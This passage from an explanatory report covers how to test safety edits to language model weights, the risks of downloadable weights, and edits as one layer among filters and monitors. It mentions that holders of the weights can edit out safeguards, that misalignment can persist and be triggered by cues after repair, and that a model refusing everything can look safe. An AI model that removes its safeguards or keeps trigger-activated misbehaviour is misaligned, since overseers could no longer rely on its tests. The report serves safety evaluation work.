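- Compare the edited model with the original and with a control, such as the same model fine-tuned on good replies to the same prompts.
- Reword the requests, let the model answer freely, and ask about things that should follow from the edit.
- Score different behaviours separately, on subjects far from the edit. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, Domingues and colleagues found that 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.
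- Add cues from the training data to the test prompts, including its format, its system prompts and their opposites.
- Measure ability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has become worse at answering can look misaligned, and one that refuses everything can look safe.
- Repeat the edit with different random seeds, and test all edits together, since a model can collapse after many individually successful fact edits.
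- If the claim is that knowledge is gone, try to bring it back with further training.

Developers who use a language model as the editor also need to check that the edit is possible, because the models in WeightBench were no better than chance at recognising impossible edits.

### Models with downloadable weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also edit out its safeguards. Test results for a published model therefore apply only to the exact version the developer tested, and the developer cannot recall copies. A sound safety assessment before publication has to consider what the model could do after others have changed it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more useful here than editing the model to refuse requests, since filtering leaves less dangerous knowledge for others to recover.

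A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on flawed data may also accidentally change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects without noticing. Kaczér and colleagues designed their comparison for providers who fine-tune models for customers on their own servers and can build defences into the process. When the weights are downloaded, whoever does the training has to choose to use those defences and repeat the tests.

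Public weights also benefit safety. Most work on persona directions and how to remove them requires access to a model's activations, and outside researchers could do much of it only because they could download the models.

### Precise repair or one layer among others

The case for using edits as precise repairs is that some unwanted behaviour depends on a few internal directions. Wang and colleagues could increase or decrease misalignment using one direction, and could nearly eliminate it with little training. A repair in the weights also needs no separate filter and can leave most other behaviour unchanged. This kind of repair may be enough for a known fault with a clear test, such as a model that repeats itself.

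Dilution, later training on good data and inoculation all left some misalignment that cues could trigger, which is a reason to treat edits as one layer of control among others. Dubiński and colleagues still consider these repairs useful, because they often eliminate misbehaviour in ordinary use and make it rarer when a trigger is present. Other layers, such as filters, monitoring and limits on what the model can access, can catch some of the remaining misbehaviour.

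Layered safeguards help less if they fail in the same cases. If two safeguards each miss 10% of bad outputs, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they miss the same outputs. An edit and a filter that developers tuned on the same eight questions could easily miss the same cases. For broad traits such as honesty, the evidence favours using an edit as one layer, alongside tests and safeguards that do not rely on the data used to make it.
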